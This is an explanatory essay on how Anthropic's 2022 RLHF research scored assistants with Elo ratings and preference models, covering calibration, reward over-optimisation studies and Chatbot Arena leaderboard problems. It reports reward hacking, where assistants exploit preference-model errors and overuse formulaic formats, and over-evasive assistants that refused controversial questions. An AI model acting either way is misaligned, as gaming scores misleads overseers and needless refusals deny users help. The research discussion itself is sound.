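Anthropic could also track its assistants' progress without asking workers for new choices. The preference model (PM) that guided RLHF training scored every response, and the researchers could convert differences between those scores into Elo points. Bai and colleagues compared the converted scores with the Elo scores from workers' choices and found significantly larger gains in the converted scores.

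### Three ways to express a probability

Bai and colleagues describe win rates, Elo scores and preference-model scores as conceptually interchangeable because each expresses how likely a worker is to choose one response over another. The formulas used to fit the Elo scores can convert any one of the three into the other two.

| Difference in PM score | Predicted win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
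| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |
| 4 | 98% | 695 |

As with Elo scores, only the differences between preference model (PM) scores are meaningful. To show several PMs on one chart, the researchers subtracted from each PM's scores its average on a few thousand responses kept out of training. They didn't always use the same set of responses, so a score of 2 in one chart may not match a score of 2 in another.

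Because a PM scores single responses, comparing its scores with a model's Elo score requires an average over many responses.

### Testing the PM's probabilities

A preference model (PM) is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often workers choose each response. Among all the pairs for which it predicts a 73% chance that workers will choose a given response, they should choose that response 73% of the time. A PM can be fairly accurate without being calibrated. If it predicted 99% for every pair and was right on 73% of them, it would be badly overconfident, and its scores would translate into Elo leads that are far too large.

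Bai and colleagues tested calibration on the static data, holding out 35% of the comparisons instead of their usual 5% to get more reliable figures. They plotted how often the PM and the worker preferred the same response against the difference between the PM's scores for the two responses, then compared the results with the curve for perfect calibration. PMs trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that workers agreed with their rankings a little more often than the score differences predicted.

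Slight under-confidence would make the PM's Elo predictions too low. It therefore can't explain why the predictions for the online models were too high.

The pairs in the calibration test came from the same workers and the same kinds of models as the training pairs. RLHF, however, trains an assistant to produce responses with higher scores than most of those in the data. Bai and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that it fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three possible reasons:

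- Good responses are harder to tell apart.
- The training data contained few very good responses.
- Two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

The last reason would lower the accuracy of even a perfectly calibrated PM, because it would correctly predict a win rate near 50% for such pairs. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the predicted probabilities were wrong. The final online PM's accuracy fell similarly, from 74% on held-out base data to 70% on rejection-sampling data and 67% on online data.

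Bai and colleagues trusted the preference model's predictions only within the range of scores the calibration test covered. Earlier in the project, they checked whether RLHF had pushed a 52B assistant's scores outside the usual range. Its helpfulness scores were still typical of the comparison data, but its harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail. They concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, which would explain why assistants from that period recommended therapy so readily. The calibration results therefore support predictions about helpfulness better than predictions about harmlessness.

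### Why the PM predicted larger gains than workers reported

Workers compared snapshots from the online training runs of the helpful and harmless (HH) model and the helpful-only model. Bai and colleagues measured each snapshot's helpfulness relative to the 52B context-distilled model that the run started from. Elo scores from the workers' choices rose significantly during training, but the preference model's predictions rose further.

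The researchers named three causes. First, there was a distribution shift between the workers' conversations, where the two tested models had written the earlier responses, and the held-out prompts, where other models had. Second, the PM may have scored the trained assistant's responses too highly relative to people's preferences. Third, PM scores and Elo scores may both fail to add up correctly over large gaps.

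To find out how much each cause mattered, the researchers calculated Elo scores for the same snapshots in four ways.

| Measurement | Conversations | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive PM prediction | Held-out prompts | Average PM score |
| Mean PM score on crowdworker data | Workers' test conversations | Average PM score |
| PM ranking on crowdworker data | Workers' test conversations | Which response the PM scored higher |
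| Crowdworker preferences | Workers' test conversations | Which response the worker chose |

Each row differs from the one above in one part of the measurement. Moving from held-out prompts to the workers' conversations keeps the PM and the kind of average the same, so it shows the effect of the conversations. This change explained a significant share of the gap. Bai and colleagues called the shift "surprisingly non-trivial", though they showed the results in a chart and didn't give the gap in points.

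The PM also showed smaller gains when it scored the workers' test conversations, so much of the apparent disagreement between PM scores and worker ratings arose because they were based on different responses. The gains may have been smaller because the shared history narrowed the differences between snapshots, or because RLHF improved the assistants more on prompts like those used in training.

Some of this effect could also come from how PMs learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a PM learns from comparisons only the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. It could add five units to the score of every response to one prompt without changing any of its predictions. These additions cancel out if all the snapshots respond to the same held-out prompts. They may not cancel when workers hold different conversations with different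 snapshots, so a snapshot's average score can partly reflect which conversations it had.

The PM might also identify the better response correctly but exaggerate how much better it is. To check this, the researchers used rankings instead of average scores. They counted a win for whichever response had the higher PM score, regardless of the margin, and fitted new Elo scores to those wins. The result hardly changed, so any remaining gap came from cases where the PM and the workers chose different responses in the same conversations.

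### Even a calibrated PM can predict too much

Some disagreement between the preference model and the workers is expected. If the model predicts a 73% win rate for one response, it also predicts that workers will choose the other 27% of the time. Researchers leave out this variation when they count the higher-scoring response as the winner every time.

As an invented example, suppose a new snapshot's response scores 2 units higher than an older snapshot's in 75% of comparisons and 2 units lower in the other 25%, for an average lead of 1 unit. Suppose also that the preference model is perfectly calibrated, so workers choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time.

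| How to calculate the lead | Win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the average difference in PM score | 73% | 174 |
| Count a win for the higher PM score | 75% | 191 |
| Count the workers' choices | 69% | 139 |

Both PM-based methods overstate the lead, even though all three methods use the same conversations and every probability is correct. Real score differences vary more than this, so the size of the effect would differ in Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues don't list this effect among their causes, but it means that not all of the gap between the PM's rankings and the workers' choices is evidence of a faulty PM.

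The researchers could have removed this effect by averaging the PM's predicted probabilities instead of its scores or choices. In the example, that average is 69%, the same as the workers' win rate. Any gap that remained in the real data would then have come from errors in those probabilities.

PM scores may also overstate large gaps. Suppose response A scores 2 units more than B, and B scores 2 units more than C. The PM predicts that workers will choose A over B 88% of the time, and B over C equally often. Because the gaps add up to 4 units, it must also predict that workers will choose A over C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true difference between A and C to be less than 4 units, even if both smaller gaps were correct.

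Occasional mistakes by workers would be enough to cause this. Suppose workers flip 5% of their choices at random, and they choose A over B and B over C about 84% of the time. Those win rates imply 97% for A over C, but the workers would choose A only 93% of the time. The effect is larger when comparing the final snapshots in a training run with the starting model, which can be several units below them, than when comparing neighbouring snapshots. None of the four measurements isolates the effect. A direct test would compare the first and last snapshots many times and check the result against the sum of the smaller steps between them.

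### Training against one PM and testing with another

Worker tests were slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also looked for a way to detect unreliable PM scores automatically. They split the static comparisons into two halves and trained a separate PM on each. They used one, the train PM, to guide RLHF and the other, the test PM, to score the same assistant's responses. If the assistant was learning to exploit errors specific to the train PM, the two scores would diverge.

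The researchers did this with assistants of all seven model sizes. In one set of runs, every assistant trained against a 52B PM, and in another, each trained against a PM of its own size. Test PMs of all seven sizes then scored every assistant. Responses were limited to 32 tokens (about 25 words), compared with 128 in the researchers' other RLHF runs, so the results may not apply exactly to longer responses.

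The two PMs' average scores were close early in training. After about 150,000 training samples (responses produced by the assistant, not comparisons by workers), the train PM began to give higher average scores than the test PM. This divergence means that the train PM's scores were overstating further progress, not that the assistant had started to get worse.

Larger PMs were more robust. When a small assistant was trained against an equally small PM, the 52B test PM eventually gave it low scores. The larger test PMs also distinguished more clearly between assistants of different sizes.

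Bai and colleagues cautioned that the experiment wasn't conclusive because both PMs could make the same mistakes. The two halves of the data came from the same pool of workers, who had judged responses from the same kinds of models. If these workers tended to prefer responses with invented web addresses, both PMs could learn the same preference, and both scores would rise as the assistant invented more addresses. The PMs also started from language models trained on the same text.

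Eisenstein and colleagues examined the effect of this shared starting point, using Anthropic's base helpfulness data. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained five PMs from each model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 PMs of each size. The largest PMs correctly predicted about 69% of held-out choices, and their accuracies hardly differed.

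But when the researchers used PMs to pick the best of 16 responses, two PMs with different starting models picked different responses more than half the time. PMs also gave higher scores to another PM's top-scoring responses if they shared its starting model. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's experiment "may understate the effect of reward hacking" (raising a score by exploiting errors in the PM).

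Combining five PMs made the scores more reliable, especially when the PMs started from different models. But assistants trained for helpfulness still learned to overuse formulaic answer formats, because all five PMs rewarded them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise notes that judges trained on related data and preferences can share the errors that training exploits. So a test PM can show that a train PM is wrong, but agreement between them is much weaker evidence that both are right.

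### When more training makes an assistant worse

The preference model (PM) scores in Anthropic's experiments overstated the assistants' progress. In other experiments, training on a PM's score for too long made the assistant worse by the standard the PM was supposed to predict, an effect researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising too hard for a PM's score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a few months after Anthropic's paper. Collecting many human choices would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" PM in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller PMs. They then optimised assistants for a smaller PM's score and checked the results with the gold PM. As optimisation continued, the smaller PM's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

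The formula they fitted for reinforcement learning is

gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

where *d* measures how far training has moved the assistant from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here those of the trained and the starting model. *α* sets the initial gain, and *β* sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The gold score peaks when log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1, so a larger *β* means that the assistant starts to get worse sooner. In these experiments, larger PMs had a smaller *β*.

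Bai and colleagues had already found that the PM score rises in a roughly straight line with *d* for much of RLHF training. They explained this with an approximation for small changes to a model, in which the score grows in proportion to the change and the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. The score should therefore grow with the square root of the divergence. But researchers can't tell from a straight line in the PM score whether the gold score has begun to level off, because they can detect over-optimisation only by comparing the PM with another standard.

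Anthropic's training included a very small penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty was 0.001 times the KL divergence, which was typically below 100, so it was usually less than 0.1 PM units, or about 17 Elo points. The researchers thought it might be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

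Anthropic also tested rejection sampling, a milder way of optimising for a PM score. In an earlier part of the project, workers compared versions of a context-distilled model that generated 1, 4, 16 or 64 responses and returned the one with the highest PM score. Versions that generated more responses had clearly higher Elo scores, so at least over this range, selecting for a higher PM score also produced responses that workers preferred.

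### Whether fresh comparisons solve the problem

Anthropic had collected the online data to give the PM more very good responses to learn from. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports that reasoning. It analysed scoring errors on different kinds of responses and concluded that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the best ones. With such errors, an assistant can look acceptable after a little training but lose most of its comparisons after more.

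In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of data collection and training. They again used a PM (the "gold" PM) in place of human workers, and their assistant had only 410 million parameters. The gap between the trained PM and the gold PM narrowed over four rounds, though gains mostly levelled off after three and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

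Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each new PM on the data from every round and restarting the assistant from its original version each time, both of which Anthropic had done in 2022. When they continued from the previous round's assistant instead, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Their results suggest that Anthropic's online method was sensible but wouldn't have completely removed over-optimisation.

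More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much an assistant can improve. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that training allows, the improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log *M*, *K*))

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the assistant needs both enough comparisons to guide it and enough freedom to move away from its starting point to use them.

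The researchers tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter PM. The formula fitted the best gains well, though one based on log *M* without the square root fitted almost equally well in several tests. √(log *M*) rises from 2.63 at 1,000 comparisons to 3.03 at 10,000 and only 3.39 at 100,000.

This limit may not apply to Anthropic's online data. Aouad and colleagues assumed that researchers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Anthropic deliberately collected comparisons of better responses, so each new comparison may have improved the PM more than another comparison of ordinary responses would have. Aouad and colleagues left this kind of data collection, and tests with human preferences, for later work.

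Over-optimisation also occurs without a PM like Anthropic's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train an assistant directly on comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions using scores from a list of criteria and tested it on a different set. The test score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training score rose to 72%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

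### What the two scores can check about each other

Elo tests can reveal over-optimisation because they use new worker choices that the preference model (PM) hasn't been trained on. If the PM predicts that a new snapshot will beat the previous one 70% of the time but workers choose it only 50% of the time, further training on that PM's score is probably no longer helping. The researchers would first need to check that both figures came from similar conversations.

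The preference model (PM) can also help check the Elo scores, because it scores responses the same way unless someone retrains it, whereas the workforce and the workers' expectations changed during the project. Suppose one snapshot leads another by 50 Elo points in March and 100 in April. If the same PM scores the responses from both tests and the gap in PM scores is the same each month, the workers' standards probably changed. If the gap in PM scores is also larger in April, the topics or conversation histories may have favoured the leading snapshot more that month. Sampling error could also explain part of a change this small.

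Neither score provides an independent check on the workers' judgement, because the PM learned from their choices. Errors that workers reward can therefore raise both scores. The experiments with gold PMs can't measure this problem, because the gold PM defines the right answer. Gao and colleagues note that this leaves out errors that arise because people may choose a response that only appears to do what they want. A PM trained on other people's choices would provide a better check, especially if it also started from a different language model.

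## Deciding which scores can be compared

The zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores from the same fit are meaningful. If the same workers compared two models under the same conditions, the higher score shows which model they preferred. To learn why they preferred it, researchers have to train both models identically except for the one thing they want to test.

### Two training runs with matched data

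Bai and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind to test whether comparisons of better responses produce a better assistant. They trained two 52B helpful-only models with RLHF, one using the base dataset of about 44,000 comparisons and the other using about 15,000 comparisons from each of the base, rejection-sampling and online rounds. The two datasets were nearly the same size, each had its own preference model (PM), and the other training settings were identical. Workers then compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the ones from the mixed data.

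The mixed run did better even though it used only about a third of the base data, so the gain can't have come from more comparisons. The researchers showed the result in a chart and didn't state the lead in points.

The experiment can't show what the online round contributed by itself, because the mixture contained as much rejection-sampling data as online data. A third run on only base and rejection-sampling data, with the same total amount of data, would have shown this. The researchers also took each run's training prompts from its own comparisons and added model-written ones, so the second model was trained on different conversations as well as with a different PM. The newer data also came from a later workforce, which may have chosen between responses more carefully.

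Each dataset also had only one run. Eisenstein and colleagues found that preference models trained on the same comparisons could still disagree about which response was best, so repeating both runs would show how much of the lead was due to luck. The lead is still the best evidence in Anthropic's paper that the kind of data made a difference, though only for helpfulness.

### Static and online models on the main chart

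The static and online models on the paper's opening chart differed in more than the kind of data, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for the same conclusion than it appears to be.

| | Static models | Online models |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 96,000 | 118,000 |
| Harmlessness comparisons (HH models only) | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Times the training program reused each response (K) | 1 | 4 |
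| Longest text the PM could read in training | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

The online dataset was 23% larger for the helpful-only models and 16% larger for the HH models, which probably mattered little. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for the accuracy of preference models trained on helpfulness data, in which accuracy rises as 0.015 times the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. A 20% increase should therefore raise accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, if the extra comparisons are of the same kind.

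The differences in training settings are harder to dismiss, because any of them could have improved the assistant without new comparisons. The researchers found that a higher K usually made training more stable, and thought the longer limit might help in long conversations. In the online runs, they also halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, after every 100,000 samples. They don't describe doing this for the static runs.

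The chart still supports the claim that workers preferred the online models. But the Elo gap between the online and static models combines the effects of fresh data, extra data and better settings, and the matched experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. That experiment compared models trained on base data with models trained on a mixture, while the static models on the chart had already been trained on rejection-sampling data.

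### The same models a few months apart

The score gaps between model sizes were smaller for the context-distilled models in 2022 than for the prompted models that Askell and colleagues had tested in 2021. In the 2021 test, workers preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 200-million-parameter one 84% of the time, a lead of 288 Elo points.

Distillation itself probably doesn't explain the change. In 2021, the distilled models lost to the prompted ones by the same small margin at 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, so distillation seems to have had little effect on the gap between the two sizes' scores.

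Bai and colleagues mainly blamed the decision to turn off top-p sampling. Without it, a model of any size can occasionally produce a strange word that spoils its response. If such words had randomly determined the winner in a quarter of the 2021 comparisons, the larger model would have won 75.5% of the time and led by about 195 points.

The workers' higher expectations could have had a similar effect. Someone used to good responses may find two poor ones about equally useless, and then choose almost at random or press the "unsure" button.

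A model that appears in both tests would give the two scales a common zero, but the gap between the same two models could still differ from one test to the other. Suppose the 52-billion-parameter model leads the small model by 288 points in the first test and by 195 in the second. In the second test, a new RLHF model also leads the 52-billion-parameter model by 200. Adding that 200 to the 288 from the first test would put the RLHF model 488 points above the small model, while the second test alone would put it 395 points above.

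The only reliable way to compare the old and new models' scores is to retest the models together, as Anthropic did for its context-distilled models. Multiplying all the 2022 Elo gaps by a fixed factor wouldn't work, because the sampling change didn't affect all models equally.

### Rejection sampling on a scale of its own

Bai and colleagues warned that their Elo scores for rejection sampling, which rose with the number of responses the PM could choose from, were not directly comparable with their other Elo results. The rejection sampling scores come from an earlier stage of the 2022 project, for which they had trained the model and its PMs with different data and settings. The version that generates a single response is a 52B context-distilled model, as is the reference point on the main chart, but they are different models, so they can't be used to join the two sets of scores.

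Anthropic gave only a rough impression, that its online models seemed to do at least about as well as rejection sampling, which chooses the best of 64 responses. The comparison matters in practice because an RLHF model that matches that quality with its first response needs far less computation. A direct test between the two would have settled the question, and Anthropic's interface could already handle rejection sampling.

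### Where the professional writers belong

The comparison with professional writers used some of the same models as the main chart but a different task. Crowdworkers ranked three endings to each conversation a writer had composed: the writer's own, one from the best online HH model and one from the best online helpful-only model. They didn't steer the conversations or send follow-ups.

The HH model's 56% win rate against the writers is equivalent to a lead of 42 Elo points, and the helpful-only model's 51% to a lead of 7. This implies that the HH model leads the helpful-only model by about 35 points. The summary at the front of the paper gives the HH model's win rate as 57%, which would increase the gap between the two models to 42 points. But the helpful-only model did better in the helpfulness tests in ordinary conversations.

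Because of this conflict, the writers can't be given a single position on the chart. If the helpful-only model leads the HH model by *x* points in the direct tests, the two estimates of the writers' score are *x* + 35 points apart. For example, a lead of 30 points would put them 65 points apart. Bai and colleagues gave the writers a band instead, which let them leave the order of their models unchanged.

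The researchers presumed that the conflict arose because the writers' prompts differed from the workers' usual requests. That is plausible, but the conflict could also be due to chance. If the two win rates came from independent sets of choices, each would need about 800 comparisons for the gap of 5 percentage points to be twice its standard error. The researchers don't report how many they collected. The workers' rankings also compare the two models directly on the writers' prompts. If the HH model clearly won that comparison, the prompts would be the likely explanation.

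The researchers' method of picking the median of 17 responses may also have had a small effect, because they used the HH model's PM to rank the responses from both models. The helpful-only model's "median" response was therefore the median according to a PM that had not been used to train that model.

Bai and colleagues found many of the prompts easy. They also thought many of the conversations were unrealistic, because few people would get much practical value from asking for such help. One prompt asked for everything about fracking. The human writer began by admitting they didn't know exactly how it works, while the model gave a short general account of the method and the arguments about it. The researchers thought the model's response might simply be better, and said they would expect models to do well on this question.

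The model did worse on harder questions. When Anthropic's researchers asked it whether five is greater than seven, it said yes. They believed they could write many questions on which people would beat the models, and that a skilled human assistant, even without internet access, would still be far more useful. The 56% therefore applies to one set of responses to one set of mostly friendly prompts, and doesn't show that the models match a professional assistant.

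### New instructions for the workers

Changing the workers' instructions can change a score even if the models and their responses stay the same. In the April 2022 research, workers rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

For the December 2022 tests in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. They said this was why the helpful-only and HH models didn't differ more in harmlessness scores. The HH model was still harder to provoke into harmful responses, but it now lost some comparisons for refusing without explanation.

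An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an evasive model is compared with a more talkative one 1,000 times in red-teaming. In 300 of the comparisons, only one response is harmful, and the evasive model wins 240 of these. In the other 700, both responses are harmless.

| Rule when both responses are harmless | Evasive model's wins in those 700 cases | Its wins in total | Elo lead |
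|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, and workers split evenly | 350 | 590 | 63 |
| Prefer the less evasive response | 210 | 450 | −35 |

The evasive model drops from first to second, although it is exactly as safe as before. So a smaller harmlessness gap in December than in April isn't evidence that HH training had become less effective.

The instruction also suited the new models, because Anthropic had trained them to explain their objections. The HH models had learned harmlessness from choices made under the old standard, but workers judged them under the new one. The change was reasonable, because an assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" is harmless but useless. Still, part of the new models' lead in harmlessness may reflect a better match with the workers' instructions.

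Anthropic kept a similar rule in later work. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), one model trained only on AI feedback became less and less helpful. It also did worse in the harmlessness test, because workers were told to mark down evasive responses when both responses were harmless. A reader who saw only its harmlessness score might think it had become more dangerous.

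### People and GPT-4 as judges

Other researchers have adapted Anthropic's procedure and used different judges. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a model, Beaver, in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small assistant with 7 billion parameters. They cited the method of Askell and colleagues but had judges compare single responses to the same prompt rather than continuing conversations. People were the judges in one version of the test, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was the judge in another.

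| Quality | Judge | Beaver's Elo gain over Alpaca after three rounds | Win rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | People | 364 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 245 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | People | 238 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268 | 82% |

Dai and colleagues called the two sets of judgements almost consistent. That is fair for the direction, because both judges found large gains in both qualities, but less fair for the size of the helpfulness gain, which differs by 119 points between them. The original model should win about one helpfulness comparison in nine by the human scores, and about one in five by GPT-4's.

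If GPT-4 had only made more random mistakes than the people did, both of its gains should have been smaller, but its harmlessness gain was larger. GPT-4 and the people probably judged by somewhat different standards, although the 30-point difference in harmlessness could also be sampling error. In either case, the same model gained 364 points with human judges and 245 with GPT-4, so a model with the first score isn't necessarily better than a model with the second.

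The researchers also had people label each response as safe or harmful. The share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for Alpaca to 2.45% for the final Beaver model. This share depends on the prompts and the labellers' standards, but a reader can understand it without knowing how good a reference model such as Alpaca was. Anthropic's harmlessness Elo scores don't measure how often a model responds harmfully. A model could lead by 200 points and still respond harmfully to half of the workers' attempts if its opponent did so more often.

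### Models from other laboratories

Anthropic's 2022 Elo tests included no models from other companies. Bai and colleagues discussed two recent projects similar to theirs, Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which also used RLHF, but took only prompts from them. They printed their own model's responses to those prompts, choosing the median of 17 each time, and encouraged readers to look through them.

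Such samples can show a model's style and some of its faults, but they don't provide a win rate. Published results from the other projects couldn't provide one either, because LaMDA's workers gave absolute ratings and InstructGPT's comparisons didn't include Anthropic's models.

Elo scores from separate experiments can be compared only if the experiments share an opponent. If one laboratory compares models A and B, and another compares C and D, no comparison links the two pairs. The results then fit equally well whether A is far better than C or far worse.

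If both laboratories also test the same reference model, their scores can be measured from the same zero point, but the gaps between scores can still differ because the workers differ. Suppose A and C would each beat the reference model 80% of the time if workers made no mistakes, a lead of 241 points. If the first laboratory's workers flip 20% of their choices by mistake, A's measured lead is 131 points. If the second laboratory's workers flip only 10%, C's lead is 182. C then appears to be 51 points better than A, although they are equally good. To make the gaps comparable, both laboratories would need the same workers, or at least workers from the same pool, with the same instructions and kinds of requests.

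Adding InstructGPT to Anthropic's own tests would have met those conditions, but Anthropic's models would have had an advantage, because mostly the same workers who judged the tests had supplied those models' training data. The fairest judges would be people whose choices had not been used to train any of the models.

### What public arenas solved and what they didn't

Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena now give models from many companies a shared pool of judges and many opponents, which was missing in 2022. But the companies want to win, and their behaviour can affect the scores.

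In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that an undisclosed policy let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

The highest of several scores tends to overstate how good that version is, even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 equally good versions and a standard error of 10 Elo points on each score, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually remove this error, but not the advantage of a version that happens to suit the arena's visitors. The public might not get that version, because the site didn't guarantee that a ranked model was the same one the company offered to customers.

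Companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that models from Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. More votes make a model's score more precise, and the company can also train on the data. In a controlled experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. That is a gain of roughly 200 Elo points, though it may not carry over to other kinds of prompts. Anthropic's models had a similar home advantage in 2022, but competitors on a public leaderboard don't all share it equally.

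Removing old models causes another problem for the fit. The site had silently removed 205 of the 243 models, though its official list named only 47. A removed model keeps a score based on the opponents and requests it faced at the time. If visitors later start asking harder questions, its score and a newer model's will reflect performance on different kinds of questions, even though a chain of shared opponents still connects the two models.

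Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of the company's models received few votes. They have a stake in the outcome, but the vote records are better evidence than their motives. They acknowledged the organisers' effort and thought some of the problems had built up gradually. They recommended that the site publish every result, including those for private versions, limit how many versions a company can test at once, and remove models of different kinds at equal rates. They also wanted it to return to a sampling method its organisers had once proposed, which gives more votes to pairs whose result is still uncertain.

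*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes more broadly from these findings that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive responses are to typical users with typical questions, and that they don't measure performance in long tasks with real consequences. The evidence on private testing and unequal data doesn't establish this, because a leaderboard could reward either persuasion or real help whether or not it had those problems. The limits on what voters can check before they choose support the criticism better. The criticism also applies to Anthropic's workers, who held longer conversations but rarely had anything at stake.

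A smaller test with hired judges avoids the companies' influence over sampling and publication. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used Anthropic's Elo method with US raters from the platform Surge AI, and collected 500 comparisons for each pair of three models. It set the score of Claude Instant 1.2, an earlier Anthropic model, to zero. The other two models were new, one with a set of principles based on public input and one with a standard set.

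| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Public principles | 6 | 0 |
| Standard principles | 8 | 22 |

The researchers described the 22-point difference as only just statistically significant and the difference in helpfulness as not significant. The number of comparisons they published implies a standard error of about 13 points for a difference, if the choices were independent and the win rates were close to 50%. By that estimate, 22 points is a borderline result.

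The same design would work for models from several laboratories, and it wouldn't need many more comparisons than Anthropic was already collecting in 2022. Twelve models make 66 pairs. Because a joint fit also uses results against shared opponents, 125 comparisons per pair would give the same standard error of about 13 points. The total would be 8,250 comparisons for each quality, fewer than the 10,274 Anthropic collected on helpfulness alone for its December 2022 tests.
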